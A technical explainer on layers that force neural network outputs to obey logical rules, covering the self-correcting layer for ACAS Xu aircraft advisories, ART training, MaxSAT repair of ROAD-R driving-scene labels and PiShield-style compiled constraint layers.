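A layer could satisfy safety and forewarning and still be nearly useless, because it could ignore the network, solve the rules at x and return the first allowed scores it found. Transparency requires the layer to keep the network's choice wherever the rules permit it.

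Transparency also keeps the layer from lowering accuracy, provided that at every input some allowed output ranks the correct class first. If the network's prediction F(x) is correct, then some allowed output ranks F(x) first, so transparency gives F^Φ(x) = F(x) and the right answer is unchanged. The layer may change a wrong answer into a right one or into a different wrong one.

The assumption fails wherever the specification itself forbids the correct class.

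### How the layer searches for an order

The layer runs these steps on each input:

1. Check whether y obeys every rule whose precondition holds at x. If it does, return y.
2. Collect the postconditions of those active rules and join them with "and".
3. Expand the result into a list of alternatives, each containing only comparisons joined by "and". Logicians call this disjunctive normal form.
4. Move the alternatives that allow F(x) to stay on top to the front of the list.
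5. Test the alternatives one by one and stop at the first satisfiable one. If none is satisfiable, return ⊥.
6. Sort the classes into an order that obeys the chosen alternative, and hand out the original scores in that order.

To expand the rules, the layer picks one alternative from each active rule in every possible way. For example, suppose a network with three classes outputs (5, 3, 1), and two rules are active:

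- Rule A: y0 > y1.
- Rule B: y1 > y0 or y2 > y0.

The output obeys rule A and breaks rule B. Rule A has one alternative and rule B has two, so the list contains two combinations, "y0 > y1 and y1 > y0" and "y0 > y1 and y2 > y0". The first is contradictory. The second puts the classes in the order 2, 0, 1, and assigning the scores 5, 3 and 1 in that order gives (3, 1, 5). Class 2 moves from last to first because no other order obeys both rules. If a third active rule required y0 > y2, both combinations would be contradictory and the layer would return ⊥.

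The length of the list depends on how the engineer writes the rules. Property 7 has two parts, one for each strong turn, and each part has four alternatives. Expanding them gives 16 alternatives, including the impossible "y3 < y4 and y4 < y3". An equivalent version has only three alternatives, because it requires one of the three other advisories to score lower than both strong turns.

### Why a graph without cycles is enough

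Each alternative is a list of comparisons joined by "and". These comparisons form a graph with arrows from higher-scoring classes to lower-scoring ones. The alternative is satisfiable exactly when this graph has no cycle, because a cycle would require some score to exceed itself.

To prove the converse, suppose there is no cycle. Then some class has no incoming arrow. We can find one by starting at any class and following incoming arrows backwards. This walk must stop, because there are finitely many classes and revisiting one would mean there is a cycle. We put the class where it stops on a list, delete that class and its arrows from the graph, and repeat, adding each new class to the end of the list. Deleting arrows cannot create a cycle, so we can continue until every class is on the list. Each arrow in the original graph leads from an earlier class on the list to a later one, so giving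 the m classes the scores m, m − 1, ..., 1 in list order satisfies every comparison.

The layer can use the same list to reassign the network's original scores. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest and assigns them to the classes in list order. If the alternative contains y0 > y2, class 0 comes before class 2 on the list and so receives a higher score. This requires only m different scores, which the network has already produced.

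An output obeys the active rules exactly when it satisfies at least one alternative on the list. If the layer finds an alternative without a cycle, it can build an output that satisfies it, and that output is allowed, which establishes safety. If every alternative contains a cycle, no allowed output exists and the layer returns ⊥, which establishes forewarning.

Reusing the original scores has a drawback when the top class changes. The new top class receives the old one's score and the same lead over the runner-up. A program that uses the top score as a measure of confidence will then assign the new class the confidence that the network assigned to the forbidden one.

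### How the layer keeps the top class

A root is a class with no incoming arrow. In a satisfiable alternative, a class can rank first exactly when it is a root. Any other class has an incoming arrow, so some class must score higher than it, while the list in the proof above can start with any root.

The layer therefore goes through the alternatives twice. On the first pass it tests only those in which F(x) is a root, and on the second it tests the rest. If any allowed output keeps F(x) on top, the first pass finds a suitable alternative. The layer generates the alternatives one at a time, so it never has to store the whole list, which can be very long.

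The graph for the right alternative can still have several roots, and an ordinary topological sort might start with any of them. Leino and colleagues therefore use a version that takes the original scores into account. It gives each class a key, which is the lowest score among the class and its ancestors (the classes from which arrows lead to it, directly or through others), and sorts the classes from highest key to lowest. If two keys are equal, the class with the smaller depth comes first. A class's depth is the length of the longest path of arrows leading to it.

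This sort always places the class at the start of an arrow before the class at its end. Suppose an arrow leads from class 0 to class 2. Every ancestor of class 0 is also an ancestor of class 2, so the key of class 2 cannot be higher than that of class 0. If the keys are equal, class 2 still comes later because it has the greater depth.

The sort also puts F(x) first whenever F(x) is a root. A root has no ancestors, so its key is its own score, and F(x) has the highest score. Every other class's key is at most its own score, so it is lower than the key of F(x).

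### Property 2 as a worked example

Suppose that property 2 applies and the scores are

y = [100, 900, 300, 140, 500].

Weak left (class 1) has the highest output, 900, and clear-of-conflict (class 0) has the lowest, 100. This breaks the rule, which requires at least one of y0 > y1, y0 > y2, y0 > y3 and y0 > y4 to hold. The layer skips y0 > y1 on the first pass because it would put clear-of-conflict above weak left. The graph for the next alternative, y0 > y2, has a single arrow from class 0 to class 2, so class 1 is a root.

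Any order that starts with class 1 and puts class 0 before class 2 will now do. The original order was 1, 4, 2, 3, 0. Moving class 0 up to just above class 2 gives 1, 4, 0, 2, 3, and handing out the scores 900, 500, 300, 140 and 100 in that order gives

y′ = [300, 900, 140, 100, 500].

The sort described above produces a different order because it moves class 2 down instead of moving class 0 up. It lowers the key of class 2 from 300 to 100, the score of its ancestor, so the order becomes 1, 4, 3, 0, 2. The result is [140, 900, 100, 300, 500], which also obeys the rule and keeps weak left on top.

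Neither result is the smallest possible change. Swapping the scores of classes 0 and 3 gives [140, 900, 300, 100, 500], which complies and leaves the other three scores unchanged. The table shows the key-based sort's output for each alternative.

| Alternative | Corrected scores | Top advisory |
|---|---|---|
| y0 > y1 | [140, 100, 500, 300, 900] | Strong right |
| y0 > y2 | [140, 900, 100, 300, 500] | Weak left |
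| y0 > y3 | [140, 900, 300, 100, 500] | Weak left |
| y0 > y4 | [140, 900, 500, 300, 100] | Weak left |

The third row is the minimal swap, but the layer stops at the second because it comes earlier in the list. The first row shows why the layer puts some alternatives ahead of others. Without that priority, it would take the first satisfiable one, and weak left would drop from best to worst. Transparency rules that out but does not constrain the order of the remaining classes. Transparency is therefore enough for a system that acts only on the top class, but it does not protect one that also uses the second-best or third-best class, for instance to offer a pilot options.

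In this example, the aircraft receives the same advisory before and after the correction, as it does with every correction under property 2. That property only forbids ranking clear-of-conflict last, and the layer can always fix a violation without changing the top advisory. Under the other eight order properties, a violation means that the top advisory is forbidden, so every correction changes the advisory the aircraft receives.

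### When the top class has to change

If no allowed output keeps F(x) on top, transparency does not restrict which class replaces it. The key-based sort puts the highest-scoring root of whichever alternative the layer chose on top. Whether that class is a sensible replacement depends on the rule.

Property 3, which forbids ranking clear-of-conflict first when an intruder is approaching head-on, works well. With the scores [900, 100, 300, 140, 500], clear-of-conflict ranks first and strong right second. Every class except clear-of-conflict is a root in each of the four alternatives, so the second-ranked class always moves to first place and the system advises strong right.

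The layer can choose a poor advisory when it corrects a violation of Property 8. The property allows only clear-of-conflict or weak left to be best, and the obvious way to write it is as two alternatives, one where clear-of-conflict beats the other four advisories and one where weak left does. Suppose the scores are [100, 500, 300, 140, 900], so that strong right ranks first and violates the property. Weak left ranks second and would satisfy it. Neither alternative allows strong right to stay first, so the layer takes whichever alternative is listed first. If that is the one for clear-of-conflict, the system issues the advisory that the network ranked last.

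Removing the comparison between clear-of-conflict and weak left avoids this, and the rule doesn't depend on which of them scores higher. The alternatives become "y0 exceeds y2, y3 and y4" and "y1 exceeds y2, y3 and y4". The rule still allows exactly the same outputs, but now both advisories are roots in either alternative. The sort puts the higher-scoring one first, so the system advises weak left. Two specifications with the same meaning can thus lead to different advisories. The layer could instead try the alternatives in a different order, starting with the one whose best root has the highest score. The safety proof would still hold, because it only requires the layer to try every alternative before it abstains.

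### The cost of the search

For m classes and k rules, Leino and colleagues give a worst-case bound of log(m) · p₁p₂⋯pₖ + m log(m). The first term is for testing the alternatives. When all k rules are active, the expanded list has p₁p₂⋯pₖ alternatives, and testing each one for a cycle takes about log(m) matrix multiplications. The second term is for the final sort of the m scores, which the layer does only once.

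Counting each matrix multiplication as a single step is reasonable for five classes, where one multiplication involves 125 additions that a graphics processor can do all at once. With 1,000 classes, one multiplication involves a billion additions, and a cycle test needs ten multiplications. An ordinary graph search would take a few thousand steps to test an alternative that contains a handful of comparisons. The matrix method does far more work in total and is faster only if the hardware can do enough of that work in parallel.

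The number of combinations is the more serious limit. Ten active rules with four alternatives each produce 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and an eleventh would bring the total to over four million. The layer stops at the first satisfiable combination, so it often tests only a few. But it must test them all before it can abstain, which makes ⊥ the slowest result to reach. With only five classes, trying all 120 orders would be much faster.

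Exponential growth is hard to avoid for arbitrary ordering rules, since deciding whether they are satisfiable is NP-complete. Some common types of rule don't need the expansion at all, however. Property 2 requires a class to rank above at least one of several others, and Guttmann and Maucher give a linear-time algorithm for the version with two alternatives. It builds the order from the bottom up:

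1. Find a class that no unmet rule requires to rank above another remaining class.
2. Place it at the bottom of the remaining positions, and delete every rule that this satisfies.
3. Repeat with the remaining classes until none are left.

If step 1 fails, every remaining class has to rank above some other remaining class. But in any order one of them must be lowest, so no allowed order exists. The same argument works for rules with four alternatives, and the method also accepts plain comparisons such as y1 > y0. A system could therefore try to keep the original top class by adding comparisons that place it above all the others. If that run fails, the system could run the algorithm again without them. With m classes, each run takes at most m rounds, no matter how many combinations the rules would expand into.

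This shortcut doesn't cover Property 3, which has the opposite form and requires a class to rank below at least one of several others. If all the rules have this form, a program can build the order from the top down. Deciding whether any order satisfies a mixture of the two types is NP-complete in general.

### Matrix operations instead of Z3

A general SMT solver such as Z3 could also decide whether the active rules are satisfiable. Leino and colleagues instead built their own solver from matrix operations so that the layer can run on the same GPU as the network. Z3 runs on a CPU, so the system would have to copy the scores out of the GPU, wait for an answer and copy the result back. Networks also often process many inputs in one batch, and matrix operations can test the whole batch together, whereas Z3 follows a different sequence of steps for each formula.

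The cycle test adapts a parallel algorithm from 1981. It starts with a table that has one row and one column per class. An entry is 1 if an arrow leads from the row's class to the column's class, 0 on the diagonal and −∞ everywhere else. The layer then multiplies the table by itself, but with addition in place of multiplication and the maximum in place of addition:

(AB)ᵢⱼ = max over k of (Aᵢₖ + Bₖⱼ).

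After one such multiplication, each entry is the length of the longest path of at most two arrows between the two classes. A second multiplication extends this to paths of up to four arrows, and a third to paths of up to eight. A cycle contains at most m arrows, so about log₂(m) multiplications are enough. For the five ACAS Xu classes, that means three multiplications.

If the graph has no cycle, every diagonal entry stays at 0, because no path leads from a class back to itself. A cycle makes a diagonal entry positive. For example, the contradictory alternative "y0 > y1 and y1 > y0" gives a table with 0 in both diagonal positions and 1 in the other two, so the top-left entry of the product is max(0 + 0, 1 + 1) = 2. If only the arrow from 0 to 1 exists, the same entry is max(0 + 0, 1 − ∞) = 0.

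The finished table also contains the information needed for the sort. An entry of 0 or more means that the row's class is the column's class or one of its ancestors, and the largest entry in a column is the depth of that column's class. The cycle test and the sort therefore share most of their computation.

Z3 would need extra instructions to meet the transparency requirement, because it returns any satisfying assignment, whether or not that assignment keeps the network's top class on top. An engineer could first query it for an assignment that keeps F(x) on top, then repeat the query without that condition if the result is "unsatisfiable".

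A general solver has an advantage when many rules are active, because it can learn from contradictions. Suppose ten rules have four alternatives each, and the first choices for rules 1 and 2 contradict each other. The solver can record this and skip all 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations that contain both choices, while the layer tests them one by one. The matrix method works best for specifications in which few rules are active at once, as in ACAS Xu.

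### Why the correction has no rounding error

The correction step compares and sorts numbers and copies the existing scores to new positions, all without rounding. The path lengths in the tables are small whole numbers, which floating-point formats represent exactly. If the layer returns scores with y′0 > y′2, the inequality therefore holds for the stored numbers as well as for the exact real numbers in a proof.

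Correcting the scores by arithmetic instead could fail because of rounding. Suppose a rule requires class 0 to beat a class with a score of 900, and the correction tries to set y0, the score of class 0, to 900 + 0.00001. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 900 are about 0.00006 apart, so the sum rounds back to 900, the two scores tie, and the output still breaks the rule.

Ties in the network's own output can cause the same failure. They are rare among 32-bit scores but common in networks that use low-precision numbers. An 8-bit score has only 256 possible values, so a classifier with 1,000 classes must produce ties. The list of classes from the topological sort is still correct when scores tie, so a system can avoid the failure by acting on the list instead of the scores.

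## What the self-correcting layer achieved in tests, and what it leaves unguaranteed

Leino and colleagues tested the layer on ACAS Xu, on a network that predicts vehicle collisions, on two image classifiers and on randomly generated rules. They had already proved that every corrected output obeys the rules, so the tests mainly measure accuracy and running time. On ACAS Xu and collision prediction, they compared the layer with ART, a training method that Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) designed to produce networks that provably obey a specification.

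| | Original | ART | Self-correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu networks that are safe | 9 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| ACAS Xu accuracy | 100% | about 96% | 100% |
| Collision rules guaranteed | 328 of 500 | 481 of 500 | 500 of 500 |

### How ART trains a network to obey rules

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's errors on examples. ART adds a second loss, which measures how badly the network might break a rule anywhere in a region of inputs. If this loss reaches zero, the network provably obeys the rule throughout the region.

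Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small network for a car. Its inputs are an object's relative speed v and direction θ, and it scores two actions, "report" (y1) and "ignore" (y2). The rule requires y1 > y2 whenever 0 ≤ v ≤ 5 and 0.5 ≤ θ ≤ 2.5, which covers objects ahead of the car that are stationary or approaching. Passing these intervals through the untrained network gives a range of −4.25 to 6.25 for y1 and 0.125 to 7.625 for y2. In the worst case these bounds allow, "ignore" outscores "report" by 7.625 − (−4.25) = 11.875. The loss is this gap divided by √2, which is the distance from that pair of scores to the line y1 = y2.

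Part of that gap comes from loose bounds. When ART halves the region along both dimensions, the largest gap in any of the four parts is 9.125, so no real input can produce 11.875. ART therefore alternates between adjusting the weights and splitting the regions with the largest loss. In the car example, it needed 11 rounds and 76 regions to bring the loss to zero.

For ACAS Xu, ART used linear bounds instead of intervals and averaged 69 seconds per network. It produces an ordinary network that needs no extra layer at run time. ART's rules can contain any linear inequality, so it can enforce property 1, which caps the clear-of-conflict score at 1500. The self-correcting layer cannot enforce that property, so its "45 of 45" result covers only the nine properties about the order of the scores.

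### What accuracy means in the ACAS Xu test

The original training and test data for ACAS Xu are not public, so Lin and colleagues sampled 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points uniformly from the input space and labeled them with the original networks' advisories. Leino and colleagues also took their test labels from the original networks. Accuracy therefore means agreement with the original network, which scores 100% by definition. A self-correcting network keeps the original weights, so it can lose accuracy only by changing the top advisory, which it did not do at any test point.

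Leino and colleagues give ART's accuracy as 94.4% on the 36 networks with known violations and 94.3% on the other nine. They do not say whether they ran ART themselves. Their figures match those Lin and colleagues report for a reduced version of ART that never splits a region, which did not make all the networks safe. The full method did, with mean accuracies of 96.10% and 96.25%, so about 96% is the fairer figure.

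The remaining gap of four points must come from ART's retraining, which has to produce a network that ART's own bounds can prove safe, rather than from safety itself. Nine of the original networks were already safe and, by definition, 100% accurate, yet ART's versions of those nine agree with them only 96.25% of the time. Lin and colleagues also distrust the labels for the other 36 networks. If the original network gives unsafe advice at a test point, the label is unsafe too, so a method that corrects the advice is scored as less accurate.

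The self-correcting layer's 100% result does not measure the quality of its replacement advisories. Most of the violations that Katz and colleagues found were of property 2, and the layer can always repair those without changing the top advisory. The known exception is the one network that violates property 8. The precondition of property 8 covers roughly a thousandth of the input space, so a uniform sample of 5,000 points would contain about five inputs that meet it, and the network might not violate the property at any of them. A more informative test would sample inputs where the network's top advisory is forbidden, then compare the layer's replacement with the advisory in the original lookup table.

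### Robustness around 500 chosen points

The collision network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, using six numbers that describe their distances, speeds and directions. Its dataset includes 500 local robustness rules, each requiring one fixed answer throughout a region around a particular data point. The original network satisfies 328 of them and has an accuracy of 99.87%. The network that Lin and colleagues trained with ART satisfies 481 and has an accuracy of 96.83%, but its architecture is different, so the three-point drop is not due only to satisfying 153 more rules.

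The self-correcting layer guarantees all 500 because the network has only two classes, and a rule that specifies which one must rank first therefore determines the prediction. Inside each region, the layer effectively looks up the answer in the rule and replaces the network's prediction whenever the two differ. Outside the regions, the layer leaves every prediction unchanged, including any that a tiny change to the input would reverse, and the network itself is no more robust than before.

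To certify robustness at an input that nobody chose in advance, a system has to examine how the network behaves around that input. Mangal and Pasareanu, who both also worked on the self-correcting layer, address this separate problem in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness* (2022).

### Image classes that have to agree with each other

CIFAR-100 is a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. Maple and oak, for example, are both in the superclass of trees. Leino and colleagues used a small network and ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with about 25 million weights. Their rules require the highest-ranked classes to belong to the same superclass as the network's first choice, so a ranking that starts with "maple" and continues with "bus" breaks them.

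About 98% of inputs led to a violation before correction, so this was a much harder test of the correction step than ACAS Xu. However, it was an easy test of accuracy, because the layer can always leave the top prediction in place and move other classes from its superclass up behind it. Transparency then guarantees that the top prediction never changes.

The rules apply whether or not the first choice is right. Suppose a photograph shows a maple, but the network ranks "bus" first and "maple" second. The layer moves "train" or "motorcycle" up behind "bus" and pushes the correct answer further down. The output now satisfies the rules, but a program that shows users the top few suggestions becomes less useful.

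### How much time the layer adds

Lin and colleagues object that correcting outputs at run time always adds overhead. Leino and colleagues respond that the layer added between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds per input on these benchmarks. This is less than a thousandth of the time available to a system that issues one advisory per second.

The delay can be large compared with the network's own running time. An ACAS Xu network needs about 13,000 multiplications, which take roughly ten microseconds on one core of an ordinary processor. Even a delay of 0.26 milliseconds is about 25 times as long. The difference is smaller on a GPU, where starting each of the network's own operations also takes a fixed amount of time. ResNet-50 takes much longer to run because it uses most of its weights many times per image, so a delay of under a millisecond is a much smaller share of the total.

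The delay varied less with the number of classes than the number of operations did. The longest delay was just over three times the shortest, although multiplying matrices for 100 classes takes 8,000 times as many additions as for five. Parallel hardware and fixed overhead probably explain the difference.

A safety-critical system also needs a limit on its worst-case running time, which an average does not provide. An engineer can calculate one for ACAS Xu, where at most one property applies at a time. The longest, property 7, expands into 16 alternatives. The cycle test for each alternative takes three small matrix multiplications, so the tests never need more than 48 multiplications in total.

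Larger specifications have no such limit, and Leino and colleagues tested the layer on more complex ones using randomly generated rule sets. But random rules may be easier than the rules engineers write. Ten comparisons between classes drawn at random from 100 rarely form a cycle, because they rarely involve the same classes, whereas ten comparisons among five advisories very often form one. Because the layer stops at the first satisfiable alternative, it can be fast on rules that seldom conflict but slow on even a few rules that conflict often.

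### Separating the rules from training

The layer works on an already trained network, and Leino and colleagues leave open how to train a network with the layer in place. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) appears to be describing this layer when it notes that safety is decoupled from training. Engineers can therefore change a rule without retraining the network or editing its weights.

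*HardNet* (2024) criticises methods that separate learning from enforcement, because the separation often reduces performance and limits joint optimisation. This criticism applies to the self-correcting layer. Its corrections are not part of training, so the network is not trained to produce a good second choice when its first choice is forbidden.

*HardNet* instead builds the constraints into the network, so its outputs satisfy them throughout training. It handles affine constraints, which are linear conditions such as the cap in property 1, and more general convex ones. Most of the ACAS Xu order properties that contain "or" are not convex, so they are better suited to the self-correcting layer. For example, property 3 forbids ranking clear-of-conflict first. The scores (5, 9, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 9, 0, 0) both obey it, but their midpoint, (5, 4.5, 4.5, 0, 0), does not.

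Repair methods change the network after training. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* uses SMT solvers to look for the safe network most similar to the original. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, use counterexamples to guide the repair and claim that it makes the network provably safe without harming accuracy. Their paper appeared a month before the one on the self-correcting layer, so SpecRepair was a possible comparison as well as ART.

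A more recent repair method adds small patch modules to the network and uses formal verification to check the result. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports provable repairs in 100% of cases on several high-dimensional datasets, and claims that the patches generalise to other inputs. The self-correcting layer cannot improve outputs for inputs outside its preconditions, because it returns those outputs unchanged. However, it requires less computation than the patch method because the network does not have to be verified.

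### Rules that the system cannot evaluate

The layer must be able to tell from the system's input whether each precondition holds. This is easy in ACAS Xu, where the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but a camera supplies only pixels. Nobody knows how to write an exact test on pixels for "a pedestrian is present", so an engineer cannot directly use the rule "if a pedestrian is present, 'stop' must rank first". The CIFAR-100 rules avoid this problem by referring to the class the network ranks first instead of the object in the photograph.

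An engineer could train a second network to detect pedestrians and use its answer as the precondition. The layer would then guarantee only that "stop" ranks first when the detector reports a pedestrian. If the detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred, the rule doesn't apply to that pedestrian and the car may continue. The layer's proof remains valid because the output broke no written rule. A rule based on a separate distance sensor, such as "if an obstacle is closer than two metres, 'stop' must rank first", would be more reliable, but it wouldn't distinguish a pedestrian from a parked car.

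An attacker can also prevent a rule from applying by feeding the system a false reading. Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, so if the intruder is 1,600 feet away but the reading is 2,000, the layer accepts even a clear-of-conflict advisory.

Safety margins can handle small, accidental errors. If the distance reading is never off by more than 100 feet, the engineer can apply property 3 to all readings from 1,400 to 1,900 feet, and the rule will be active whenever the true distance requires it. Margins don't stop an attacker who can choose any reading, and they can also make rules conflict. In the repaired toy specification, rule A applies from x = 0.5 upwards and rule B below 0.5. To allow for an error of 0.05, rule A has to start at 0.45 and rule B extend to 0.55. Both rules are then active for readings between 0.45 and 0.55, so the layer has to abstain there.

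### Compliant advisories that are still bad

A rule can exclude one bad advisory and leave several others. Property 3 forbids only clear-of-conflict, so a turn towards the intruder's path complies, as does a turn away from it. The layer corrects a violation by promoting the network's second-ranked advisory, but there is little reason to trust that advisory when the network has made a serious mistake at the same input.

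Stricter rules leave the network fewer choices. Property 5, for example, accepts only the output "strong right". But engineers have to know the correct output before they can write such a rule, and if they could do that for every situation, they would not need the network.

Most inputs also don't meet the preconditions of the stricter rules. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the ACAS Xu input space. It matters more than that fraction suggests, because dangerous encounters are concentrated in a few small regions, but it still doesn't apply to an intruder at 1,900 feet. The layer also checks each output separately, so under property 3 it would accept alternating left and right turns that leave the aircraft on course for a collision. Excluding this requires rules about sequences of outputs.

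### What happens after an abstention

The layer never abstains on the nine ACAS Xu order properties, but under other specifications it can abstain by returning ⊥, and the rest of the system must then handle the abstention. A medical classifier can pass the case to a doctor, but an aircraft that receives no advisory keeps flying on its present course, as it would under a clear-of-conflict advisory. If one of the conflicting rules forbids clear-of-conflict, abstaining therefore has the same physical effect as the forbidden advisory.

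When no ranking of the advisories can obey all the rules at an input, engineers have to decide which rule should give way, because a specification that treats every rule as compulsory does not determine this. They therefore need to choose a fallback before deployment, such as a fixed manoeuvre or a handover to a pilot with enough time to react.

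## Repairing sets of labels: road scenes and Sudoku

ACAS Xu issues one advisory at a time, but a network that describes a street scene has to produce many labels at once, because "car", "moving away" and "in the same lane" can all be true of a single object. The network gives each label its own score between 0 and 1, and the system outputs every label whose score exceeds a threshold. Reordering the scores, as the self-correcting layer does, cannot change how many labels exceed the threshold, so these systems need a different kind of correction.

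### ROAD-R: 41 labels and 243 rules

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added logical rules to an existing dataset of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Boxes in the videos mark road users and traffic lights, and each box has labels from 10 agents, 19 actions and 12 locations.

Of the 243 rules, 214 forbid two labels from being on together, such as "red" and "green". Another 27 have the form "if this label is on, at least one of these others must be on". For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The last two require every box to have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light to have a location.

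Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that every human annotation in the dataset obeys. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians don't always do so. They also dropped the rule that nothing can move both towards and away from the car, because some annotations break it by mistake.

None of the rules has a precondition on the image, so the solver checks the same formula for every box. One satisfiability check before deployment therefore covers every input. The labels of any correctly annotated box satisfy the formula, so a system with these rules never has to abstain. The rules still allow only 4,985,868 of the 2⁴¹ possible label sets, or about one in 440,000.

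Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video-recognition models on the dataset without the rules. With a threshold of 0.1, more than 90% of each model's predictions broke at least one rule, and with a threshold of 0.9 the figure reached 99%. A typical prediction broke about two rules. A high threshold probably causes more violations because it leaves some boxes without an agent or location label. All six models sometimes labeled a traffic light both red and green. A more accurate model could still break more rules, as RCGRU did compared with C2D.

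### Finding the cheapest repair with MaxSAT

An ordinary SAT solver could find an allowed label set for each box, but it would ignore the scores and might return the same set every time. Giunchiglia and colleagues use MaxSAT instead:

1. Compare each score with the threshold to get 41 true/false labels.
2. Give the solver the 243 rules as compulsory clauses.
3. Add each current label as an optional clause, with a price for flipping it.
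4. Run the solver, which returns the allowed label set with the lowest total price.
5. Move the score of each flipped label just past the threshold, by 0.001.

If the labels already obey the rules, the cheapest answer is to change nothing.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a traffic light scores 0.9 for "red" and 0.6 for "green". A simple penalty for flipping a label is the distance between its score and the threshold. The only relevant rule is that the two labels cannot both be on.

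| Red | Green | Cost | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 | No |
| On | Off | 0.1 | Yes |
| Off | On | 0.4 | Yes |
| Off | Off | 0.5 | Yes |

The solver switches "green" off at a cost of 0.1.

The repair with the lowest total penalty can flip more labels than necessary. Suppose a box scores 0.6 for "car", 0.4 for "traffic light" and 0.9 for "red", so thresholding labels it a red car. Suppose also that the only rules are that a car cannot be red, a car cannot be a traffic light, and anything red must be a traffic light. Switching "red" off takes one flip, with a penalty of 0.4. Switching "car" off and "traffic light" on takes two flips, but the total penalty is only 0.2 because both labels' scores are close to the threshold. MaxSAT therefore selects the second repair, which is also the more plausible reading of the scene.

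### How the prices affect accuracy

Giunchiglia and colleagues tested three ways to set the penalty for flipping a label. The first, minimal distance, sets every penalty to 1, so the solver changes as few labels as possible. The second uses the label's average precision, a measure of how reliably the model detects that label. The third multiplies the average precision by the model's confidence in its current answer, which is the score if the label is on and 1 minus the score if it is off.

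The third scheme can reverse the result for the traffic light. If the model's average precision is 0.3 for "red" and 0.6 for "green", the penalty is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for switching "red" off and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for switching "green" off, so the solver drops "red" despite its higher score.

The table shows each model's accuracy as frame mean average precision, from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough.

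| Model | No correction | Minimal distance | Average precision | Average precision × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.67 | 27.69 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 30.15 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 30.78 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 30.51 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 29.39 | 29.80 | 29.82 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.86 |

Minimal distance lowered accuracy for every model, by up to 0.4 points. The other two schemes never lowered it and raised it by at most 0.18 points. These figures use the best of nine thresholds for each model and scheme, which may account for some of the gain. The effects are small even though the solver changed most predictions, probably because average precision depends on how a label's scores rank across boxes. Moving a score from 0.51 to 0.499 barely affects that ranking.

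Giunchiglia and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for breaking the rules. The best version of this penalty raised RCGRU's accuracy from 30.78 to 31.78, and adding MaxSAT correction raised it to 31.81, so most of the gain came from training. The penalty did not significantly reduce violations in any of the six models, but MaxSAT correction guaranteed that the outputs followed the rules.

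None of the three schemes accounts for harm. Wrongly dropping "red" could send a car into a junction, whereas wrongly dropping "green" only makes it wait. An engineer could therefore set a higher penalty for switching "red" off. MaxSAT can also attach penalties to breaking rules, so an engineer could decide in advance which rule to break when two conflict. ROAD-R does not need this because its rules never conflict.

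The MaxSAT solver took about a millisecond at most. Deciding whether a repair exists below a given penalty is NP-complete, so the solver could take much longer on larger rule sets.

### Compiling the rules into a layer

Some systems avoid running a solver on each input by doing the logical reasoning once, before deployment. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that turns a file of rules into a network layer. Each line is one rule, either a clause about true/false labels or a linear inequality. Engineers can use the layer during training or add it to a trained network.

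One of the package's example files has four rules for the labels "traffic light", "red", "yellow" and "green". When "traffic light" is on, the first rule requires at least one colour and the other three forbid any two colours together. None of the rules applies when "traffic light" is off, so the layer would leave an output with "red" and "green" on unchanged. ROAD-R rules out such outputs by forbidding "red" and "green" together regardless of the other labels.

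The layer corrects the outputs one at a time, in a fixed order, and never goes back to an earlier one. It could therefore get stuck. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, give a small example with two rules:

x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ > 5.

Suppose the network outputs (3, 3) and the layer starts with x₁. Neither rule limits x₁ by itself, so the layer would leave it at 3. But then x₂ would have to be at most 3 and greater than 5, which is impossible.

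To prevent this, the compiler eliminates x₂ in advance by combining the two rules into x₁ > 5. The layer raises x₁ to just above 5 and then does the same for x₂. With a margin of 0.1, the result is (5.1, 5.1). If the network had output (7, 3), x₁ would already comply and the result would be (7, 5.1).

With more variables, the compiler eliminates the last one, then the one before it, and so on. Each step produces the rules that the remaining variables must obey so that the eliminated one still has an allowed value. At run time, the layer goes through the variables in the opposite order and always finds an allowed value for the next one.

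CCN+, a layer for true/false labels, uses the same method. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) points out that different label orders produce different layers. In the red car example, a layer that starts with "car" keeps it on and later switches "red" off, while a layer that starts with "red" keeps it on, then switches "traffic light" on and "car" off. The order takes the place of MaxSAT's weights, so engineers should put the most reliable labels first.

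### Inequalities that contain "or"

The disjunctive layer of Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, extends this method to linear inequalities joined by "or". Their example has three rules:

- x₅ ≥ x₁
- x₅ ≤ x₂ or x₅ ≥ x₃
- x₅ ≤ x₄

If the first four values are 1, 3, 6 and 9, then x₅ must lie between 1 and 3 or between 6 and 9. The layer moves a value between 3 and 6 to whichever of those two numbers is nearer, so 4 becomes 3 and 5 becomes 6.

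For other values of the first four variables, x₅ might have no allowed value at all. The compiler finds the condition that prevents this in two steps:

1. Combine the first two rules. Since x₅ is at least x₁, it can be at most x₂ only if x₁ ≤ x₂. This gives "x₁ ≤ x₂ or x₅ ≥ x₃".
2. Combine each lower bound on x₅ with the upper bound x₅ ≤ x₄. This gives "x₁ ≤ x₄" and "x₁ ≤ x₂ or x₃ ≤ x₄".

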